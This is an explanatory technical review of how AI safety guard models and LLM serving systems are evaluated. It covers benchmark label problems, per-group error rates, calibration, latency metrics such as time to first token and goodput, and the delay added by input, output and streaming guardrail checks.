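The premise that one miss is worse than one false alarm is reasonable for many products, but how many of each a guard makes depends on the share of items that are harmful. On the paper's test items, 55% of which are harmful, Qwen Guard raises about 1.8 extra false alarms for every extra harmful item it catches compared with Nemotron. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, it would raise about 218, which an operator who accepts 1.8 may well reject.

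Even if misses matter more than false alarms, that isn't enough reason to rank guards by recall, because a program that flagged everything would come first. It would also have a higher F1 than eight of the 14 guards, mainly because so much of the test content is harmful. Qwen Guard ranks fifth by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

The labels are another problem. About 85% of the items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that Perspective, rather than people, scored for toxicity. The researchers labelled an item harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. For these items, "recall" therefore measures agreement with Perspective about categories that include profanity and harassment. Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts but 92% of those from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 20% and 81%, respectively.

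These two guards may therefore have been applying a narrower policy rather than missing harm. Because gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy as part of its input, its recall also depends on the policies the researchers wrote. Perspective scored the opening of each text together with its continuation, but according to the paper, the guards were tested only on prompts. Some guards' verdicts may therefore have been compared with labels based on words the guards did not receive.

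All 35,938 safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts too. They are not ordinary questions to an assistant, and many have Perspective scores just below the cut-off, so Qwen Guard's false positive rate of 46% is probably higher than a shop would see. The paper lists this reliance on a single source as a limitation.

Moving the cut-off changes the guards' F1 scores and ranking, even though their verdicts stay the same. With a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of items count as harmful and Qwen Guard has the highest F1, 82%. With a cut-off of 0.7, 24% count as harmful, and Qwen Guard drops to tenth place with an F1 of 49%. The researchers defend 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results all five leading guards have their highest F1 at 0.4.

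The ranking also depends on how the items are weighted. The paper counts every item equally, so two sets of dangerous requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, make up only 0.6% of the harmful items. Qwen Guard flagged 55% of StrongREJECT's requests, while the next five guards in the ranking flagged all of them. Weighting the four sources equally, as Artificial Analysis does, would put Qwen Guard's recall at 82% and move it from first place to sixth.

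The 4B model's first place also depends on counting "controversial" texts as unsafe. If they counted as safe, its recall would be 47% and its false positive rate 7%. The researchers justify the stricter reading partly by its higher F1 (76% instead of 61%). If only 1% of texts were harmful, the strict reading would have the lower F1, about 4% compared with 11% for the loose one. On a different collection of harmful and harmless requests, *RealGuard* (2026) found that the same model had a higher F1 in loose mode (84%, with a recall of 78%) than in strict mode (77%, with a recall of 95%).

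The breakdown by type of harm is more useful than the ranking. Across the 14 guards, recall averaged 78% for suicide and self-harm but 43% for threats. No guard led in every category. MD-Judge caught 99% of the suicide and self-harm items but 43% of the profanity. A mental health service could reasonably prefer it to Qwen Guard, though the test included only 173 items on suicide and self-harm.

### Error rates by language, dialect and group

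A guard's overall false positive rate can look normal even when the guard works badly for some users. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers write in a regional dialect, and the guard flags 14% of their acceptable messages and 4% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%.

An evaluator can find such a gap by calculating recall and the false positive rate separately for each group. Small groups need extra data, because with 100 acceptable messages in the dialect, the 14% has a margin of error of about 7 points. A more direct test is to write the same harmless messages in both dialects and count how often the verdict changes. Malik and colleagues found that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity can flip hate speech labels, which is a good reason to run this test.

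Precision is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on prevalence, which may differ between them. A detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity in both countries would have a precision of 24% on HateDay's Indian posts, 1.7% of which were hateful, and about 3% on its Kenyan posts, 0.2% of which were hateful. Differences in prevalence may therefore explain some of the variation in the average precision that Tonneau and colleagues report for the best detector in each sample.

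| Sample | Hateful posts | Average precision of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Scores mostly fall as prevalence falls, but Nigeria is an exception. The best detector on the Nigerian sample was a classifier whose training used partly the same definition of hate as HateDay's annotators. Across the 12 samples, detection was better where academic datasets focused more on the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. With only 12 samples, neither result is conclusive.

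Detection also depends on which group is attacked. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate made up a larger share of the hateful posts the detectors missed than of all hateful posts. HateCheck's templates, described earlier, isolate this effect better.

The scores of guard models for chat products also vary by language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode scored 91.1 in Arabic, 89.4 in English and 82.7 in Chinese, while Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9 in English and 79.2 in Russian. Guards therefore don't always score highest in English. A single combined score per language doesn't show whether speakers of that language face more missed harm or more false alarms.

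### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful, so that about 80% of the messages scoring about 0.8 are harmful. Halving every score would make a well-calibrated detector poorly calibrated but would not change its AUC, which depends only on how it ranks messages.

Calibration matters if the score guides a decision, such as which messages an employee should read first, or if the operator wants to set a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. Some guards produce no score to calibrate. *CircleGuardBench* contrasts general language models, which reason their way to a verdict, with Llama Guard, which outputs probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and moderation services, which give a score for each category. Artificial Analysis converted every model's output into "safe" or "unsafe", so its comparison cannot show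 whether any scores are calibrated.

Prevalence affects calibration as strongly as it affects precision. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on data that are half harmful. A score of 0.8 then means four harmful messages for every acceptable one. If the messages of each kind stay similar but their proportions change, the new ratio is

4 × (harmful / acceptable in live traffic)

At a prevalence of 7%, the odds that a message scoring 0.8 is harmful are 4 × 7/93 = 0.30, so only 23% of such messages are harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, about 4% are. The composition of the training data can similarly shift a guard's judgements. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples led its model to reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

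An operator can check calibration by sorting a labelled sample of its own traffic into bands of similar scores and comparing each band's average score with the share of its messages that are harmful. Calibration error weights each band's gap by its number of messages, so when harm is rare the error can be small even if the high scores are far off. If 960 of 1,000 messages score 0.01 and 1% of them are harmful, that band has no gap. If the other 40 score 0.8 and 25% of them are harmful, their band has a gap of 55 points, but the overall error is only 0.04 × 55 = 2.2 points. The bands near the threshold therefore need checking separately, with enough labelled messages in each. The operator can then replace each raw score with the observed share of harmful messages in its band, and repeat the check when the traffic changes.

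## How latency is defined and measured

Evaluators separately measure how long a user waits for the first word of an answer and how long the rest takes to arrive, because these two kinds of latency have different causes.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model generates a response in two phases, called prefill and decode in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026). During prefill, the model processes its whole input: the operator's instructions, any retrieved passages and the user's question. It can process the input tokens in parallel, and it keeps intermediate results for each one in a memory store called the key-value cache. During decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the hardware has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)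 and the growing cache from memory.

Computing power usually limits prefill speed, while memory speed limits decode speed. Prefill time grows roughly in proportion to input length, and decode time in proportion to answer length. A system therefore spends most of its time on prefill when it gives a one-line answer about a long manual, and on decode when it writes a long essay on a short question.

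Some techniques speed up one phase and slow down the other. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This shortens decode if most of the drafted tokens are right, but the small model has to read the prompt too, so the first token arrives later.

Servers also handle many requests at once, and a long prompt can delay shorter ones behind it. Splitting the long prompt into chunks reduces that delay but lengthens the prompt's own prefill.

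### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about returning headphones. The first token arrives after 400 milliseconds (ms), each later token arrives 25 ms after the one before, and the answer has 301 tokens, or about 225 words.

| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | arrival of the first token − sending of the request | 400 ms |
| Inter-token latency | arrival of a token − arrival of the previous token | 25 ms for each gap |
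| End-to-end latency | arrival of the last token − sending of the request | 400 + 300 × 25 = 7,900 ms |
| Time per output token | (end-to-end latency − time to first token) / (output tokens − 1) | 7,500 / 300 = 25 ms |

The customer waits 7.9 seconds for the complete answer. Halving the time to first token would save 0.2 seconds, while halving the time per output token would save 3.75 seconds. An 11-token answer would take 400 + 10 × 25 = 650 ms, of which the time to first token would be 400 ms.

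These figures assume that the product streams the answer. Without streaming, the customer sees nothing for 7.9 seconds, so the time to first token equals the end-to-end latency.

Time per output token is an average, so it can hide a long pause. If 299 of the gaps lasted 15 ms and one lasted about 3 seconds, the average would still be 25 ms, but the customer would see the text freeze. Gaikwad therefore also defines the maximum pause, the longest gap within a response. The network can also make gaps uneven by delivering several tokens together after a delay, so Gaikwad uses "inter-token latency" only for gaps at the server and "time between tokens" for gaps at the user's device.

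### Why averages mislead

Suppose 980 of 1,000 customers wait 0.4 seconds for the first token and 20 wait 20 seconds. The mean is 0.79 seconds, although no customer waited 0.79 seconds. A system that always took 0.79 seconds would have the same mean but no long delays.

Percentiles show the difference between the two systems. The 99th percentile, or P99, is the value below which 99% of the measurements fall. In this example, the median (P50) and P95 are both 0.4 seconds, but P99 is 20 seconds, so an operator who looked only at P95 would miss the slow responses.

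High percentiles need large samples. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements for P99 and 10,000 for P99.9. Even with 1,000, only about 10 requests will be slower than the true P99, and the count could easily be 5 or 15 by chance.

Rare delays also become common when one task requires several calls to a model. If each of five calls is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of chains with at least one slow call is

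1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If 1% of calls are slow, independently of one another, a chain of 50 calls, which an agent may need for a long task, has a 39% chance of including at least one slow call. For 99% of five-call chains to avoid slow calls, only 0.2% of calls could be slow. Slow calls may cluster at busy times, which would affect fewer chains but delay each of them more than once. An operator whose product makes several calls per task should therefore measure the time to complete the whole task as well as the latency of each call.

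### Throughput and goodput

Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time. Evaluators count either output tokens or requests:

token throughput = output tokens from all requests / duration of the test

request throughput = completed requests / duration of the test

Throughput usually rises as more people use a system, until the hardware reaches its limit. After that, further requests mainly add to the queue. In NVIDIA's published figures for a guard model, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 100 to 250 increased the time to first token from 179 to 983 ms and reduced throughput by 6%.

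Goodput counts only the requests that meet every latency limit the operator has set:

goodput = request throughput × share of completed requests that meet every limit

In the following invented test, the shop wants the first token within 500 ms and a time per output token of at most 50 ms.

| Requests arriving per second | Completed per second | Meet both limits | Goodput per second |
|---|---|---|---|
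| 5 | 5 | 99% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 15 | 14 | 50% | 7 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 10% | 1.45 |

Throughput is highest in the last row, where nine out of ten customers wait too long. Goodput is highest at 10 requests per second, but that may still be too many for the shop, since one customer in five gets slow service. If 99% of requests must meet both limits, the shop can accept only 5 per second. Gaikwad calls the highest load at which a system still meets its targets the "sustainable load".

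Measuring goodput requires checking both limits for each request, because it can't be calculated from the share of requests that meet each limit separately. At 10 requests per second, for example, 90% of requests might meet the limit for the first token and 85% might meet the limit for later tokens. Out of 100 requests, 10 then miss the first limit and 15 miss the second. If the 10 are all among the 15, 85 requests meet both limits, but if the two groups don't overlap, only 75 do. Goodput could therefore be anywhere from 7.5 to 8.5 requests per second. Multiplying the two shares gives 76.5%, but this assumes that the delays are unrelated, and a busy server is likely to cause both.

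Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) recommends that buyers compare systems by goodput per dollar. This is better than comparing maximum throughput, but goodput has weaknesses. A request that misses a latency limit by a millisecond counts the same as one that misses it by a minute. A system tuned only for goodput would do best to serve late requests last, because they no longer count, and those customers would wait even longer. Reporting P99 latency alongside goodput would reveal these delays.

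The choice of latency limits can also decide which system performs better. Research on a serving system called TaiChi, described by Nexithon Technologies, compared running both phases on the same machines with running them on separate ones. Shared machines did better when the limit for the first token was strict and the limit for later tokens was loose, and separate machines did better in the opposite case. A vendor could therefore choose limits that favour its own design.

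Goodput counts any answer that meets the latency limits, even if it is wrong or unpleasant to read. An answer with a false return period counts if it arrives on time, and the answer that froze for three seconds counts because its average of 25 ms is within the limit. For agents, Gaikwad defines "agentic goodput" as the share of tasks that the system completes correctly and within the stated targets. This is a percentage, while other definitions use a rate, so the unit needs checking. BentoML's *Key metrics for LLM inference* defines goodput as requests per second, but its example reports the share of requests that met the limits, which was 4 of 6, or 67%.

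### Why two latency figures may not be comparable

Measured latency depends on when the timer starts and stops. Suppose the customer's 400 ms wait for the first token consists of 80 ms on the network, 100 ms in a queue, 70 ms searching the shop's documents and 150 ms of prefill. A timer that covered only prefill would show 150 ms. It would also exclude the time taken by any checks that run before the model. Some systems send an empty first token, which would stop the timer before the customer saw anything.

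Latency depends on the pattern of requests as well as their number. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each wait for an answer before sending the next request. In an open-loop test, requests arrive at a set rate however slow the system is. Suppose a system can complete 10 requests per second. With 20 users in a closed loop, the average request takes 2 seconds. If 12 requests per second arrive in an open loop, 120 are waiting after a minute, and a new request then waits about 12 seconds.

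NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking* recommends closed-loop tests because the queue in an open-loop test can grow without limit, but Gaikwad notes that they cannot show how a system behaves when overloaded. A shop that expects a rush of customers needs an open-loop test, since customers don't wait for one another before asking questions. Its test should also include bursts, because ten requests arriving together cause a longer queue than ten spread evenly over a second.

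A longer prompt increases the time to first token. If the shop's search program supplies ten passages instead of two, the model has to process several times as much text. A published figure for short prompts would then be far too low for the shop.

Caching can remove much of the work of prefill. When several prompts start with the same text, a server can reuse the stored results for that part. If 1,500 of a prompt's 2,000 tokens are standing instructions that the server has already processed, only 500 remain, and prefill takes about a quarter of the time. A test that repeats one prompt would reuse nearly everything and make the system look much faster than it would be with varied questions.

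A high rate of cache reuse can also be realistic, because in conversations with agents each new prompt repeats the earlier exchange. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the input in its coding benchmark came from the cache. Caching can also greatly shorten users' waits. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which additional cache storage raised the share of successful requests with a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97% on the same hardware.

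Tokens are not a standard unit either, because each model has its own tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens. The same answer may be 300 tokens for one model and 400 for another. At 25 ms per token, the first model finishes the answer about 7.5 seconds after prefill. At 20 ms per token, the second takes about 8 seconds, although its time per output token is lower. Measuring the time for a comparable amount of text is therefore a safer way to compare models.

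Measurement tools calculate the same metric in different ways. NVIDIA compares its own tool, GenAI-Perf, with another called LLMPerf:

- GenAI-Perf excludes the first token when it calculates inter-token latency, and LLMPerf includes it. For the 11-token answer above, dividing the full 650 ms by 11 tokens would give 59 ms instead of 25.
- GenAI-Perf calculates throughput from the first request to the last response. LLMPerf uses the whole duration of the test, including time spent preparing prompts and storing results. NVIDIA found that this could take up 33% of a test with one request at a time. A system that produced 30 tokens per second would then appear to produce 20.
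- GenAI-Perf keeps the number of active requests constant. LLMPerf sends a batch and waits until every request in it has finished, so the load falls towards the end of each batch.

When requests differ in length, the average time per token also depends on whether evaluators average over answers or over the gaps between tokens. Suppose one answer has 10 gaps of 100 ms and another has 300 gaps of 25 ms. Averaging the two answers' times per output token gives 62.5 ms, because each answer counts equally. Averaging all 310 gaps gives 27.4 ms, because 300 of them come from the longer answer. BentoML suggests averaging over answers to compare the delay of individual requests, and over gaps to measure the speed of the whole system.

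Time to first token can be nearly meaningless for reasoning models, because they write intermediate steps before they answer and many products hide this text. NVIDIA gives their typical output as 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. If a model wrote 1,000 hidden tokens at the speed in the example, the customer would see the first word after 0.4 + 1,000 × 0.025 = 25.4 seconds, but a test that counted hidden tokens would measure 400 ms. For such models, an operator should measure the time to the first visible token of the answer.

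### What the IETF draft would standardise

Gaikwad, an independent researcher, wrote the terminology draft alone for the IETF, which also hosts the workloads draft described earlier. The current version, from August 2026, is a working document and not yet a standard. It expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

The draft would give each metric one definition and require testers to disclose the choices that affect it. They would have to state which parts of the system they tested, where they placed the timer, whether they counted an empty token as the first, which tokenizer they used, how requests arrived and how they averaged the results. They would also have to report the sample size with every percentile and describe the hardware, software and settings.

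Another rule would require testers to exclude the warm-up period at the start of a test or report it separately. A system is often slower during this period because its caches are empty and some of its software is still loading or compiling.

The draft doesn't set test procedures or say what delay is acceptable. Without common workloads, two vendors could disclose everything and still publish figures that can't be compared. *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), also a draft, proposes standard workloads in six groups, including interactive chat and multi-step chains. It would require disclosure of whether a system's limits on output length count only visible tokens.

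### The limits in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, a series of speed tests from MLCommons, standardizes many of these choices. Each test specifies a model, a dataset and an accuracy target, and companies submit results from their own systems. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random and the system has to stay within latency limits. Some models also have an interactive scenario with stricter limits. The table shows limits from rounds up to 2025.

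| Model | Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | server | 2 s | 200 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | interactive | 450 ms | 40 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B | server | 6 s | 175 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | server | 2 s | 100 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | interactive | 500 ms | 30 ms |

Latency limits depend on the task as well as on users' needs. MLCommons allows 6 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B because the model is large and its prompts average 9,400 tokens. At least 99% of requests must meet that limit (P99).

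A system can meet both limits and still take minutes to answer. The average answer in the 405B test has 680 tokens, so a system exactly at the limits would take 6 + 679 × 0.175 = 125 seconds. According to Guía Hardware's *What are the tokens per second measured by MLPerf*, a test of reasoning models has limits of 2 seconds and 80 ms, with an average output of 3,880 tokens. At those limits, an average response would take more than five minutes.

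The latest round, v6.1, appeared in September 2026. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the round added a test of a complete retrieval-augmented generation pipeline, including passage search and re-ranking. This is the closest MLPerf test to the shop's assistant. The round also permits speculative decoding in two interactive tests. Submitters tune their systems for the tests, and the results exclude the queues and rate limits of a commercial service, so the shop could see longer delays on the same hardware.

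Stricter latency limits usually reduce throughput, but published results can exaggerate or hide the effect. In the previous round, v6.0, NVIDIA reported about 2.5 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 with no latency limit, 1.6 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. But for GPT-OSS-120B, throughput was slightly higher in the server scenario than without a limit. A latency limit can't make a system faster, so the figures probably come from different systems or settings. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that the results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel in that round are only partly comparable.

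### Which delays users notice

MLCommons set the interactive limits for Llama 2 70B after reviewing industry research, user surveys and the speed of services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in late 2024. It concluded that a median speed of 20 to 50 tokens per second was critical for a smooth experience. To keep service steady at busy times, it required at least 25 tokens per second at P99.

This is fairly weak evidence about what users notice. MLCommons doesn't describe the surveys or show how delay affected behaviour, such as how many people gave up waiting. The speed of popular services shows what companies could provide at the time, and their users may have become used to it.

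Reading speed is another guide to how fast a system needs to generate text. MLCommons calculates that 100 ms per token is about 480 words per minute, which is much faster than most people read, and that 30 ms per token is about 1,600. Someone who reads a reply as it appears may therefore gain little from the faster rate. The extra speed matters more to a programmer who needs a complete block of code, or to a customer who skims the answer for a date.

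Acceptable delays also vary by product. BentoML suggests a first token within 500 ms for a chatbot and within 100 ms for code completion, but considers a total of 30 seconds acceptable for a long report that someone reads once a day. These are rules of thumb from a company that sells software for running models. An operator could get better evidence by adding a short delay to randomly chosen conversations and comparing how many customers leave with and without the delay.

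### The whole operating range

A single latency limit suits only some products, and a system that does well at one load may do badly at another. In March 2026, MLCommons released a demonstration of MLPerf Endpoints, a test that measures each system at many load levels. The test program sends requests to the system's web address, so it can test commercial services and a company's own servers in the same way.

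MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* varies the number of simultaneous requests from run to run because latency rises steeply as a system approaches full use, and averages hide this rise. The main chart plots total throughput against the speed each user receives, so a buyer can choose the part of the range that matches the product.

MLCommons (2026) also connects the measured points on the chart with steps instead of sloping lines, so that the chart shows only performance a system has actually achieved. Suppose the first token takes 0.5 seconds with 10 simultaneous requests and 5 seconds with 100. A straight line would put the time at 2.75 seconds with 55 requests, but the system might run out of memory at 40 and already take 4 seconds.

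Results from version 1.0, published in November 2026, show how wide the range can be. Nexithon Technologies gives these figures for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system.

| | 5 simultaneous requests | 1,536 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output per second | 804 tokens | 48,929 tokens |
| Output per second for each user | 160.9 tokens | 31.9 tokens |
| Time to first token, P90 | 0.2 s | 9.2 s |

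At the higher load, the system produces 61 times as much text, but one user in ten waits more than nine seconds for a response to start. An operator processing documents overnight might accept that delay, but the shop could not.

Even with these charts, a company can choose a favourable comparison. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin system produced more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the older GB300 when both gave each user at least 50 tokens per second. The P90 time to first token was 4.7 seconds on Vera Rubin and 2.3 seconds on GB300. If a buyer required a first token within 3 seconds, Vera Rubin would have to run at a lower load, and its advantage would probably shrink. NVIDIA's figures for Vera Rubin are provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

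Whether a system meets the 50-token minimum depends on how a user's speed is calculated. The per-user figures in the table are total throughput divided by the number of simultaneous requests. Calculated this way, the speeds in NVIDIA's comparison are 40 tokens per second for Vera Rubin and 46 for GB300, both below the minimum. NVIDIA quotes averages of 50.4 and 56.2 from the benchmark, which must use a different calculation. A buyer who compared two systems without checking how each speed was calculated could see a difference of about 20% that came from the method and not the hardware.

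## The time and computation that checks add

A customer who waits for an answer may also wait for the checks on it. Overhead is whatever a check adds to the same system without it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, measure two kinds, the second on GPUs, the chips that run most language models:

extra delay = average response time with the check − average response time without it

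memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the check − peak GPU memory without it

Computation and money need separate figures, because a check on a second machine may add no delay and still raise the bill.

An average can even make a check seem to speed up a system. Wang and colleagues found that some input checks had a negative extra delay, because a system that blocks a message can skip generating an answer. Suppose the shop's input check takes 150 ms, flags 78 of 1,000 messages as before, and every answer takes 7.9 seconds. The 922 customers whose messages pass wait 8.05 seconds, and the other 78 get a refusal after 0.15 seconds. The average falls to 7.43 seconds, although everyone who received an answer waited longer. Evaluators should therefore measure extra delay on messages that pass the check. Most of the guards Wang and colleagues tested added less than half a second on ordinary prompts.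 GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest.

### Before, beside or after the model

The delay a check adds depends on when it runs as well as how long it takes. In the earlier example, the first token arrived after 400 ms and 300 more followed at intervals of 25 ms. The table shows that example with one kind of check added at a time, each taking 150 ms.

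| Check | First visible word | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 s | 7.90 s |
| Input check before the model | 0.55 s | 8.05 s |
| Input check alongside the model | 0.40 s | 7.90 s |
| Output check on the full text | 8.05 s | 8.05 s |
| Output check after every 50 tokens | 1.78 s | 8.05 s |

In the third row, the system starts the check and the model together and withholds the first token until the check has finished. A 600 ms check would delay that token by 200 ms. Running the two together saves time but uses some extra computation, because the model starts work on messages that the check then blocks. An input check that alters the message has to run first because the model needs the altered text.

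Parallel checks can also slow each other down. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination detector with two parts, one of which takes up to 81 ms and the other up to 198 ms. In theory, running them together takes only as long as the slower part, but in a test on two GPUs in one machine, it took 33% longer. If the same slowdown applied at the maximum times, running the parts in parallel would take about 263 ms, hardly less than the 279 ms needed to run them one after the other.

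An output check that waits for the full text lengthens the whole request by only 2%, but the customer waits 20 times as long for the first word. Operators therefore need to measure the change in time to first token as well as the total added delay. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the documentation for a service that passes requests to language models, reports that checking text with Llama Guard 3 8B typically adds about 500 ms per request. If a customer's product asks for a streamed answer, one version of the service holds back the whole answer until the check is complete. Another streams the answer immediately and only logs the verdict, so the check can't stop a harmful answer.

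### Checking while the answer streams

A system can avoid this choice by checking the answer in pieces. If the shop's system holds back each 50-token chunk until it passes the check, the first words appear after 1.78 seconds. The 301-token answer then needs seven checks. If the guard rereads the answer from the start each time without storing its earlier results, it processes 1,351 tokens in total instead of 301.

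The system could instead display each token as soon as it is generated and stop the answer when the check flags something, but the customer may then see some harmful text. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the harmful text and the flag. Suppose the harmful text begins at token 120. With chunks of 50 tokens, the next check starts after token 150, and the model produces six more tokens during the 150 ms check. The detection delay is 36 tokens, or about 27 words. A check that ran at every token and flagged token 127 would have a delay of seven tokens, or about five words.

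Checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks after each sentence, counts a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point. If each check independently had a 1% false positive rate, seven checks would stop 7% of safe answers and 301 checks would stop 95%. Scores for neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but an operator still has to set the threshold using whole responses. Some systems wait for two unsafe verdicts in a row, which reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

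A streaming check also has to judge a sentence before it is complete. Suppose the shop's assistant is explaining how to recycle headphones and has written "A punctured battery can explode, so". A check might flag the word "explode" before the safety advice arrives. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes over-refusal of sensitive but harmless text partly to checks not seeing later tokens.

Guards can raise false alarms in harmful responses too, by flagging them before the harm starts. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that two existing token-level guards tended to stop the text before the first harmful token, which annotators had marked in 300 responses. Ordinary recall counts such a stop as a success, and so does SentGuard's "Detection@K", the share of harmful responses that a guard flags within the first K sentences. If the harm starts in the fourth sentence, a flag in the second improves the score even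 though the guard has interrupted harmless text.

The benchmark SingStreamBench tests whether a guard flags responses too early or too late. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, explains that older tests are too easy because most of their harmful responses turn harmful almost immediately, so a guard can do well by reacting to the question. SingStreamBench's 210 manually verified responses include polite refusals of harmful requests, safe openings with safe endings, and harmful passages that follow background information or answers to harmless questions.

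A language model located the onset of harm in each response by labelling the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it labelled the text unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added, so a guard that flags the harmful word itself, halfway through that sentence, will appear several tokens late.

SingStreamBench's main score is a token-level AUC, the chance that a token after harmful content begins scores higher than a safe one. A version of SingProbe, the team's own detector, scored 0.96, and the best of four versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate streaming guard, scored 0.89. The benchmark does not report detection delay in tokens, so an operator would still need to choose a threshold and count the tokens that users see before the flag.

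### Reading the model's own states

SingProbe is a small classifier that uses hidden states from three layers of the language model. The model computes these states anyway, so no second model has to process the text. At each token, SingProbe gives separate scores for the user's intent, the harmfulness of the response and the likelihood of hallucination.

The Ant Group team timed SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, using inputs of 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,024. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, SingProbe added 0.18% to 0.45% to the time between tokens. At 0.45%, the shop's 301-token answer would take 34 ms longer. Running SingProbe on the prompt as well added about 0.9% to 2.3% to the time to first token.

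Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (*Run One, Get Two*, 2026) independently tested SingProbe on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, processing one request at a time. They compared it with a Qwen3Guard-Stream model the same size as the main model, and with their own method, ToRA, which runs a modified copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original layers. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a sample of safe responses.

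| | SingProbe | Qwen3Guard-Stream | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added time per token | 1.2–1.7% | 84–89% | 2.8–4.0% |
| Added memory, about 8,000 tokens of context | 6 MiB | 2,049 MiB | 9 MiB |
| Harmful responses caught, 5% limit | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Harmful responses caught, 1% limit | 49% | 61% | 60% |
| Median detection delay, 5% limit | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Median detection delay, 1% limit | 12 tokens | 17 tokens | 8 tokens |
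| Safe responses flagged in another dataset, 5% limit | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% |

SingProbe added the least overhead, but it missed more than a quarter of the harmful responses even at the looser limit. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the other two methods also raised more false alarms on a second set of safe responses (last row). The detection delays need to be read alongside the share caught, because they cover only the responses that each check flagged.

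The 84–89% overhead for the separate guard is an extreme case because the guard was as large as the model it checked. The same small guard would add a much smaller percentage overhead to a model with 100 billion parameters. If the shop's model slowed by 86%, its answer would take 14.3 seconds instead of 7.9.

The choice of benchmark also matters. The 813 harmful responses used for the table come from the developers of Qwen3Guard. On SingStreamBench, Zibakhsh and colleagues found that SingProbe separated harmful from safe responses best, with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.93 for ToRA. They point out that the same language model marked the onsets in SingStreamBench and labelled SingProbe's training data.

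### Several checks in a row

Operators often combine checks for different problems. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* adds three layers of checks to a Llama 3.1 70B chatbot that answers questions about a company, and tests it on 215 interactions. One layer, jailbreak detection, looks for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

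| Checks | Average delay | 95th percentile | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75% |
| Harmful content, in input and output | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83% |
| The same, with jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89% |
| The same, with jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 99% |

The first layer adds 0.38 seconds, and all three together add 0.53 seconds. The first layer covers both input and output, which helps explain why it adds more time than the later ones. An AI-generated summary on the page mistakenly attributes the total, "about half a second", to the first layer alone. The table shows a larger gain in compliance from topic control than from the first layer (about 10 points, compared with 8), although NVIDIA writes that the first layer brings the greatest gain.

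The three layers add 0.53 seconds to NVIDIA's short answers, an increase of 58%. The same delay would add 7% to the shop's 7.9-second answer, so the percentage means little without the original response time. Latency rose more at the 95th percentile, by 0.69 seconds, than on average. NVIDIA, which makes these checks, doesn't report how many acceptable messages they blocked.

Much simpler programs can screen messages at very low cost. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained a classifier that counts words and phrases and runs on an ordinary processor. On jailbreak attempts from the same sources as its training data, it had an F1 of 96% and took 3.4 ms per message. A 2-billion-parameter model on a GPU had an F1 of 97% and took 48.5 ms. The estimated cost per million messages was $0.17 for the classifier and $13.54 for the larger model.

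These costs apply to a machine that handles one message at a time and is never idle. The cost per message would be lower if a GPU processed many messages together and higher if it stood idle overnight. Majhi and colleagues also used rental prices for smaller machines than the ones they timed, so the actual costs could be higher.

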